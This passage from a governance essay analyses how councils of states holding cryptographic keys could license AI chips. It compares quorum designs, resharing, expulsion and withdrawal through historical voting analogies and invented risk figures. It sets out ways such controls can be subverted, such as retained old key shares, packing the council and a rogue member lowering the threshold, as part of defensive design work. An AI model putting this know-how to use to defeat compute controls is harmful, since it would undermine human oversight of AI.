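When each group consists of one alliance, the compound rule makes wrongful signing 28 times less likely, but it also lets any one alliance block signing. When the alliances cut across the groups, the rule has no effect, because any two alliances together have two members in every group. Designers who mainly fear wrongful signing should therefore put likely allies in the same group. A state that wanted to weaken the rule could try to have an ally placed in a different group.

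Chips can enforce a compound quorum by checking separate signatures and counting them by group. If there is a single shared key, designers could divide it among the three groups, so that all three are needed, and then divide each group's share so that any two of its members can use it. *Cryptanalysis of a Class of Ideal Secret Sharing Schemes* (2026) shows that one class of more compact schemes doesn't enforce the group minimums, because any set of holders that reaches the overall minimum can recover the secret. Nine holders using such a scheme would have a 6-of-9 system instead of a compound quorum.

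### The European Union's two majorities

Member governments vote on laws in the Council of the European Union. According to the Council's *Qualified majority*, most laws need the support of 55% of member states (15 of 27), and those states must represent at least 65% of the EU's population. An abstention counts as a vote against, just as a keyholder's missing signature would.

The population rule alone would let three large states block a law, so a blocking minority must include at least four states (Poptcheva and Devaney, 2014).

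The nine-holder system could borrow this safeguard by accepting either two signatures from each group or any seven signatures. Blocking a licence would then take three holders, at least two of them in the same group, instead of two. However, if two whole groups conspired, they would need only one accomplice in the third group instead of two.

The EU's January 2026 vote on a trade agreement with Mercosur, a South American trade bloc, shows how such a rule directs bargaining towards a few governments. France, Poland, Ireland, Austria and Hungary voted against the agreement and Belgium abstained. These six countries have about 31% of the EU's population, and blocking requires more than 35%. Adding Italy's 13% would have been enough, but Italy voted in favour, which ended any chance of a blocking minority, according to RTÉ's *Writing was on the wall prior to EU-Mercosur vote*.

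The Financial Express' *EU envoys provisionally approve signing of record Mercosur trade deal* cites a diplomat who said Italy had moved from "no" in December to "yes". In between, the European Commission had offered governments early use of about €45 billion in farm funds, as FACE's *Member States agree on EU–MERCOSUR trade deal, but Parliament requests legal analysis* reports. Such offers could be ordinary compromise, since farmers were the agreement's main opponents. They also did not always work, as Ireland voted against the agreement even after winning an extension of an exemption from nitrate rules that no other member has.

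### Ozone, seabed minerals and nuclear energy

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has had two kinds of compound quorum. Its parties can tighten limits on the chemicals by a two-thirds vote, but only if they fail to reach consensus (*Montreal Protocol*). At first, the states in favour also had to account for at least half of the parties' consumption of the chemicals. UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)* (1990) replaced this condition with separate majorities of developing countries and of all other parties.

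Under the original rule, a country that used more than half of the chemicals could have blocked any change alone. A chip agreement that counted computing power in the same way would give a veto to the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing capacity. Parallel majorities remove that veto and give poorer countries a joint one. The London Amendment also created a fund to cover developing countries' costs of complying.

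The parties adjusted their limits in 1990, 1992, 1995 and 1997, among other years, according to UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol*. This is good evidence that a treaty with parallel majorities can adapt, but weaker evidence about how the majorities work under pressure, because the parties may have settled these changes by consensus.

The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters, divides its Council into chambers. The Council has 36 members, and some seats are reserved for particular interests, such as large consumers or importers of the minerals (International Seabed Authority's *Structure and Mandate of the Council*). Important decisions need a two-thirds majority and fail if a majority in any chamber opposes them (treaty text, ChanRobles Virtual Law Library). Three of the four chambers have only four members each, so three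 states can block a decision that the other 33 support. On many questions, one of the Authority's organs must propose a decision and another must make it (Wolfrum 1995).

A chamber of the Council blocks a proposal only by voting against it, so its members can let a decision pass by abstaining. Key holders can't do this, because a holder who abstains adds no signature. A government that didn't want to be seen approving a licence would have to sign it anyway or block it.

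The International Seabed Authority's written criteria did not settle who would fill the seats on its Council. vLex records that the Authority at first failed to agree on the Council's membership. Its draft decision for the 2027 to 2030 terms still makes the election subject to understandings within the regional and interest groups (International Seabed Authority (2026)). According to UNCLOS Debate, the Nixon administration proposed voting by chambers in 1970. The United States never joined the Authority, even though it got this voting rule.

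The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, has a 35-member Board. Each year, the outgoing Board designates the member states most advanced in nuclear technology, usually 13, to serve on the next one. The conference of all member states elects the other 22 for two-year terms. A chip agreement could likewise reserve seats for states that lead in chipmaking or AI, so that the holders could change with the technology without a new treaty. But the sitting members would decide which states counted as advanced. Changing the number of seats is much harder than changing who fills them. A 1999 amendment to enlarge the IAEA's Board to 43 members had still not taken effect 25 years later, because too few states had ratified it.

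### Terms, recusal and expulsion

Fixed terms let the parties to an agreement drop a holder without proving misconduct. They also give other states a reason to wait their turn instead of leaving the agreement. But a government near the end of its term as a holder has less to lose from expulsion, and each change of holder creates a technical risk described below.

Recusal is particularly awkward in a compound quorum. If one of a group's three holders steps aside, both of the others must sign, and either can block the licence by refusing. Reserve officials would therefore be essential.

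A disloyal holder can be hard to expel because it may have allies among the other holders. The European Union can suspend a member's voting rights under its Article 7 procedure, but only after all the other members agree that it has seriously breached the EU's values, so a single ally can protect it. The European Parliament began this procedure against Hungary in 2018, and Hungary was still on the Council of the EU's agenda eight years later, according to the Council's *General Affairs Council* (2026).

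A lower bar for expulsion would help against small blocs. In a 5-of-7 system where any five of the other six holders could expel a member, that member would need two allies to block the expulsion. A bloc of three could therefore protect its members, and a bloc of six could expel the seventh holder for refusing to go along with it.

### Why removed holders may still be able to sign

Holders who share a single key can replace a member without changing the chips. They do this by resharing, which gives a new group new shares of the same key. In the earlier 2-of-3 example, the secret is 7 and holders A, B and C have the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16) on a line with slope 3.

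To remove C, the others add a second line that passes through zero, say with slope 2. The new line has slope 5 and still crosses the axis at 7. A's point becomes (1, 12), B's becomes (2, 17), and a new holder, D, receives (4, 27). C's old point and a new point can't recover 7. With B's new point, for example, it gives a line that crosses the axis at 19. But if B has kept the old point (2, 13), B and C can still recover 7. In practice the holders do this without anyone seeing the line or the secret.

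Blockchain Commons' *Resharing Shares* gives the same warning about the FROST threshold signature scheme, because resharing doesn't revoke the old shares. *CHURP* (Maram, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) shows how a group can hand a secret to an entirely different group even if an attacker controls almost half of each. The method relies on holders discarding their old shares, and *Pivot* (2026) also assumes secure erasure.

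At least n − k + 1 holders, the same number as in a blocking set, must erase their old shares, because otherwise k old shares survive. In a 5-of-7 system that means three holders, who must come from the six remaining members because the expelled holder will presumably keep its share. A higher quorum reduces the number who must be honest, down to one if every holder's signature is required.

A departing holder cannot prove that it has kept no copy of its key share, unless secure hardware has held the share from the start. This makes frequent rotation risky. Suppose a 5-of-7 council replaces all its members every two years, and each former holder has a 30% chance of having kept its share and being willing to misuse it. Each retired council then has a 2.9% chance of containing at least five such holders. After ten replacements, the chance that at least one retired council could sign is about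 25%.

A new key solves the problem if the chips can be made to accept it and reject the old one. A list of separate keys has an advantage over a shared key here, because a firmware update can delete the expelled holder's key. For theft, however, Porechna (2026) points out in *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* that refreshing the shares of a shared key defeats a thief who has stolen too few of them, while a stolen separate key remains usable until the system replaces it. Petrie's off-switch has a permanent public key, so removing a holder depends entirely on erasure.

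### Controlling who gets in

Anyone who controls admission can pack the council with allies. Suppose three of seven holders form a bloc and the quorum is five. If the quorum stays at five as members join, the bloc needs only two recruits to sign whatever it likes. If the quorum stays at five sevenths of the membership, the bloc needs seven recruits, for ten of 14 votes. Even then, a single holder with two recruits could block a decision, because seven of the nine members would have to sign and only six others would remain.

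The technical procedure for resharing can give existing holders the same power. Sygma, which links different blockchains, needs only a threshold of its old key holders to create shares for a new group, so those holders control who joins. In a 5-of-7 system with this rule, five holders could drop the other two and lower the quorum to three. Any three of the remaining five could then repeat the process and make themselves the only holders. The original five could already sign anything they agreed on, but resharing would let three of them keep that power after the five no longer agreed.

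The League of Entropy is a group of organisations that use a shared key to produce public random numbers. *drand v2.0 security post-mortem* (McClurg, 2025) describes a flaw in the group's software that could have let a single rogue member send commands on the other members' behalf. That member could have reshared the key repeatedly, accepting each change in the others' names, to remove them and lower the threshold until it could recover the whole key. The flaw had been in the software since June 2024, even though reviewers had read every line and auditors had checked changes to the cryptography. A member reported it in February 2025, and the developers released a fix the next day. McClurg is confident that nobody exploited it on any major network, because the other members would have noticed at once.

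The safest rule against packing is to require every holder's consent to a new member, but this lets any one holder keep out a qualified state or demand concessions for admitting it. The EU admits new members only by unanimous agreement. BiEPAG's *How to Overcome the Veto?* argues that member states have so many chances to obstruct a candidate that the candidate's progress often bears little relation to its reforms. Vetoes are also difficult to remove later. In September 2026, eleven EU countries called for an end to "obstructive" vetoes on foreign policy (Euronews, *11 EU countries demand end to 'obstructive' vetoes on foreign policy*), but that change would itself need unanimous agreement.

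Fixing the membership permanently prevents packing, but states without a seat may refuse to use the chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that hardware-based governance is limited more by adoption than by technology. Foster's group might manage without outsiders' consent for a while because its members control the choke points, but outsiders would then have a strong reason to develop their own chips. A compromise is to fix the number of seats in each group and let the states that fill them change under published criteria, much as the IAEA does with its designated seats. This would stop a bloc from adding seats, though the bloc could still try to influence who filled them.

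Admitting rivals after allies could leave the founders able to sign licences without the rivals, though it may seem easier than bringing everyone in at once. Belfield follows this order in a plan for a US-led AI project, leaving agreements with adversaries to the last phase. If six allies began with a 4-of-6 key and later admitted China by resharing it, any four of them who had kept their old shares could still sign licences without China's knowledge. China would have good reason to insist on a new key, and any chips that could not accept one would remain under the founders' control.

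## Separate quorums for separate powers, tested against the same pressures

Even if the founders of a key council agreed on its members, no single quorum would suit all of its powers. Suppose seven states used a 5-of-7 quorum for everything. Three of them could shut down chips by refusing to renew licences, and five could rewrite the rules against the other two. With a quorum of three, shutting down chips would take five refusals, but any three states could rewrite the rules. With a quorum of seven, nobody could impose a rule on an unwilling state, but any one state could shut down the others' chips.

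The council could set a different quorum for each power. The numbers below are one possible choice for seven holders.

| Power | Signatures needed | Refusals that block it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewing an ordinary licence | 3 | 5 | Three holders can keep a forbidden user running |
| Licensing a very large training run | 5 | 3 | Three holders can stall a legitimate project |
| Extending the existing rules | 4 | 4 | Four holders can keep a faulty rule in force |
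| Changing the rules | 7 | 1 | One holder can veto an urgent repair |
| Admitting a holder or changing a quorum | 7 | 1 | One holder can keep out a qualified state |

The table has no separate row for denying a user because, in a licence system, denial means not renewing the licence. With a renewal quorum of three, five holders must therefore refuse before anyone's chips stop. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie suggest going further and accepting a licence from any one of several major states, so that disabling anyone's chips would require all of them to agree. Ansari notes that such schemes exist only as concepts, without a detailed design.

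Five holders could still single out a victim. Petrie and colleagues discuss a similar danger in location checks, where a chip must get a reply from a trusted server nearby. If the chip's request is anonymous, the server cannot ignore one owner and answer the rest. Licence requests could be anonymous too, since a random number need not reveal whose chip produced it. But then the holders could not deny licences to smuggled chips either. They might also refuse to answer any request that didn't identify its sender, a weakness Petrie and colleagues acknowledge in their own scheme.

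Very large training runs need a higher quorum because a dangerous one may do irreversible harm. Enforcing that quorum requires chips that can recognise such a run. Petrie's off-switch only counts operations, and Petrie leaves licences for particular workloads to future work. Even a more capable chip could miss a run that a developer had divided up. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a system made of several neural networks, each small enough to be allowed. A chip that trains one of them has no straightforward way to detect the others.

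Rules bind everyone, so changing them should need the widest consent. However, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that a smaller majority could adjust a setting within a range fixed in advance. For example, five of the seven holders might be able to move the limit on training runs up or down by a factor of ten, while a larger change would need all seven. The council could then respond quickly to new evidence, but only if the founders had foreseen which settings would matter.

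Changing the membership or the quorums must be at least as hard as using any other power, because holders who can change them can gain the other powers. If four holders could expel the other three, they could then change the rules unanimously. Even a rule that let six holders expel the seventh would end each holder's veto.

Separate quorums also need separate keys, or separate signatures that the chip counts against the quorum required for the action they approve. If one threshold key served every purpose, the three holders who can renew a licence could also use it to sign a new rule. The extra keys have to be guarded, and they give the chip more to check.

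### Limits that no quorum could override

A council could also set up the system so that no quorum can make certain decisions. Aarne and Petrie consider four ways to do this and concede that two of them would be technically difficult.

The first is a baseline, a restricted mode that a chip falls back to when its licence or rules expire. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights for computing. A chip might run anything if it could confirm that it was in a small cluster with a slow connection to the outside world. The permitted size would roughly match what a malicious group could obtain anyway, such as a few consumer graphics cards. If the baseline covered most everyday uses, expired rules would no longer be a disaster, and states might accept a voting system in which they had no veto. However, Aarne and Petrie doubt that major states would accept being shut out of advanced AI research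 indefinitely.

Early versions of the hardware probably could not support a baseline. Its level is also hard to choose, because a generous baseline leaves little to govern and a strict one is almost the same as having none. Worse, if someone found a flaw in the baseline, the council could not repair the chips without their owners' cooperation, because the baseline is designed so that nobody can take it away.

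The risk it creates may also grow. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. If the amount needed halved every year, a cluster that is harmless today could in five years train models that now take 32 times as much computing. Small clusters may be able to train a model together even over slow connections. Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, and one project whose machines exchanged results only every 38 minutes.

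Another limit would be irrevocable permission for particular workloads. Authorities could sign a specific model with its safeguards, or a common scientific simulation, as safe to run forever. Petrie and colleagues point out that most chips that only run finished models might then need no licence, so a deadlocked or hostile council could not switch off existing services. But people may not discover how a model can be misused until long after its release, when nobody could withdraw the permission. Petrie and colleagues also warn that states able to grant themselves such permissions could undermine the international rules. A permanent permission should therefore need as many signatures as a rule change, even if an ordinary licence needs only one.

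The council could also adopt rules about future rules, such as a ban on ever making chips report their owners' activities. Such rules were central to the original idea for these devices, which came from David Dalrymple, one of Petrie's co-authors. To enforce such a ban, the chip would need a permanent layer of software that could check any proposed rule and recognise a forbidden one. Engineers would have to get this layer right the first time and define terms such as "backdoor" and "kill switch" precisely. Petrie and colleagues think this is most likely infeasible, at least in early versions. A ban on unfair treatment would be harder still, because nobody knows how to state in code that a rule must not favour particular countries. Even a ban that worked could be dangerous, because it might block a measure needed in a later emergency.

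A ratchet, which lets rules become looser but never stricter, is easier to build. The council would not force anyone to install updates, and owners would install only those that gave them more freedom. Since the old rules would never expire, a holder could not use its veto to threaten a shutdown.

The drawback is that the council couldn't respond to a newly discovered danger, and owners could ignore fixes to a rule that failed to block what it should. Aarne and Petrie think a ratchet makes most sense after a major AI accident, when governments might ban all large workloads on the new chips and then add exceptions as they learned which were safe. But if a bloc pushed through a reckless exception, it would be permanent, so each loosening should require very wide consent.

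### Five designs under the same pressures

These limits would take years to develop, so early councils would depend mainly on their quorums and members. The table below tests five possible designs for issuing licences. In the first, all five holders belong to one alliance. The largest alliance has four members in the 5-of-7 council and three in the design where any one of five holders can issue a licence. In the other two designs, each bloc or group is a separate alliance.

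| Design | Fewest holders for wrongful signing | Fewest holders to block | One power controls itself and two allies | A shock turns one whole alliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5, all allies | 3 | 3 | Can sign and block | Can sign and block |
| 5-of-7, mixed states | 5 | 3 | Can block | Can block, and is one signature short of signing |
| Three blocs, all must sign | 3 | 1 | Can block | Can block |
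| Nine holders in three groups, two needed from each | 6 | 2 | Can block | Can block |
| Any one of five | 1 | 5 | Can sign | Can sign |

The 3-of-5 alliance fails by abuse. Signing and blocking each take three holders, so a leading power with two dependable allies can license its own forbidden projects and switch off a rival's chips. The design in which any one holder can issue a licence also fails by abuse, but only by permitting too much. A power can already sign alone, so two allies add nothing, and even with them it cannot shut anyone down.

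The three-bloc design fails through paralysis, because any one bloc can stop every licence. Wrongful signing requires all three, which is reassuring if they are rivals. But part of the design's weakness is harder to see because it lies in the blocs' own voting rules. The table assumes that the power and its two allies are in the same bloc and can control it. If the two allies led the other two blocs, the power would control everything.

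In the nine-holder design, what a conspiracy can do depends more on which groups its members sit in than on how many members it has. A power and one ally in the same group can block every licence, but a power and two allies in three different groups can neither sign nor block. Whoever assigns holders to groups therefore decides what each alliance can do. The 5-of-7 council depends less on such choices and resists wrongful signing fairly well, but a power with two allies can still block every licence.

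These counts are reliable only if the holders are separate from one another. *The Sum of Its Parts* (2020) describes how to find the smallest groups that can block or split a network whose members choose whom to trust. *Crawling the MobileCoin Quorum System* (2021) applied this method to a working cryptocurrency, then treated computers that shared an owner, country or internet provider as one. A single organisation could block the network, and so could the computers in the Netherlands. Microsoft, as an internet provider, could block or split it. The counts for a key council should be redone in the same way whenever holders change hosts or suppliers.

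### Which mistake is worse

The best design depends on how bad a wrongful shutdown is compared with a wrongful permission. Suppose each holder or bloc has a 10% chance of turning in a given year. One percentage point of that comes from a shock that turns the whole of one of the alliances described above, and the rest is independent. These chances are invented, but they allow a fair comparison. The designs are ranked by expected harm, which is the chance of each failure multiplied by how bad it is, added across the two failures. A rank of 1 is best.

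| Design | Chance that enough turn to sign | Chance that enough turn to block | Rank if both are equally bad | Rank if wrongful permission is 100 times worse | Rank if wrongful shutdown is 100 times worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5, all allies | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 5-of-7, mixed states | 0.28% | 3.2% | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Three blocs | 0.1% | 27.1% | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Nine holders in groups | 0.003% | 8.6% | 3 | 1 | 4 |
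| Any one of five | 39.8% | 0.01% | 5 | 5 | 1 |

The 3-of-5 alliance narrowly ranks first when a wrongful permission and a wrongful shutdown are equally bad. If the chance of a shock rose from 1% to 3%, with each holder's total risk still at 10%, the 5-of-7 council would overtake it. The 5-of-7 council also takes the lead once a wrongful permission is slightly worse than a wrongful shutdown, and the nine-holder design replaces it once the permission is about 19 times worse. Licences from any one of five holders become the best choice when a wrongful shutdown is about 23 times worse than a wrongful permission. The three-bloc design never ranks first, because it is only slightly safer than the 5-of-7 council and has a far higher risk of deadlock.

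People who disagree about the quorum may therefore agree about the politics and differ only in which mistake they fear. Someone who thinks one reckless training run could kill millions should favour the nine-holder design, while someone who thinks hospitals and power grids will soon depend on these chips should want any one of five holders to be able to renew the chips' licences. One council could satisfy both by using different quorums for research and for existing services, provided the chips could distinguish the two uses.

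A baseline that kept essential services running without a licence would also change the ranking. A shutdown would do much less damage, which would strengthen the case for a strict quorum. A council should therefore design the baseline and the quorum together. If it adopted the nine-holder rule first and planned to add a baseline later, it would face its worst risk of paralysis in the meantime.

### Leaving with home-made chips

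Quorums bind only states that continue to use the licensed chips. Aarne and Petrie note that a state able to make its own chips could gradually leave the arrangement by making them without the controls, though the other states would have time to react. Aarne and Petrie suggest spreading the supply chain so that no state or bloc could produce advanced chips alone. No country has a complete supply chain for advanced chips now.

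China is the most likely to try. Huawei plans to launch two new AI chips in the first and third quarters of 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The chips are part of a drive for self-sufficiency under American export controls. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that Huawei still trails Nvidia's best products but is exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt. If a state that left the agreement could export its chips, countries without chip factories might leave too.

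A state's ability to leave limits what a council can demand of it, whether the demand is abusive or sensible. Suppose replacing its licensed chips would cost a state $50 billion, including the computing lost in the meantime, and the state looks ten years ahead. It would accept demands costing up to $5 billion a year and leave if they cost more. If better domestic chips cut the cost of leaving to $10 billion, the council could extort only $1 billion a year. But the council also could not hold the state to a safety rule that cost more than that, unless the state itself valued the rule.

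Harsh treatment can make it easier for a state to leave the system. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model in which overly strict export controls speed up a rival's own chipmaking. There may also be little time to build the system before states can leave it. Ansari expects the main hardware controls to take six to eight years or more to develop and spread, and the concentration of chipmaking they depend on to erode by some time between about 2032 and 2036.

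A state can leave the treaty without gaining sole control of its chips. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends that states give four months' notice of withdrawal. Finke had in mind a country outside the agreement that had obtained enough chips to catch up, and the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months. But Finke assumed that the members did not hold keys to one another's machines. If they did, a state could leave lawfully after four months and still need its former partners' signatures for every old chip it owned. Petrie notes that new hardware usually takes years to design and make, and longer to displace the old.

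An agreement would need to specify what happens to those chips. If the council kept licensing them, leaving would be easy and the agreement would not restrain anyone for long. If licences stopped on the day a state gave notice, states would hesitate to join. A middle course would be to continue ordinary licences for a few years but refuse licences for large training runs.

If a holder left and was not replaced, licences would become easier to block, as they do when a holder stands aside, and the three-bloc council could not act at all. Where any one of five holders can sign, renewals would continue, but the departed holder could also keep licensing anything it liked until the chips accepted a new key. Under any design, the members would need to agree in advance how to replace a departing holder, because they might not have a quorum to decide after it left.

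States could avoid much of this by using the chips only to prove that they were keeping the agreement, so that there would be no licences to withhold. Aarne and Petrie think this would probably be more stable than enforced rules, because a state that caught its rival cheating could respond at once instead of being stuck with locked chips. But the agreement could also collapse at once, leaving both sides free to use all their chips for the forbidden work.

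Petrie and colleagues describe a compromise in which each state locks its own chips to agreed rules for a fixed period and cannot unlock them early. The states could take turns locking a few chips at a time, so that neither risked much on the other's promise. They could also promise to renew each lock well before it expired. A state that planned to leave would then reveal this by missing a renewal while its chips were still bound by the rules.
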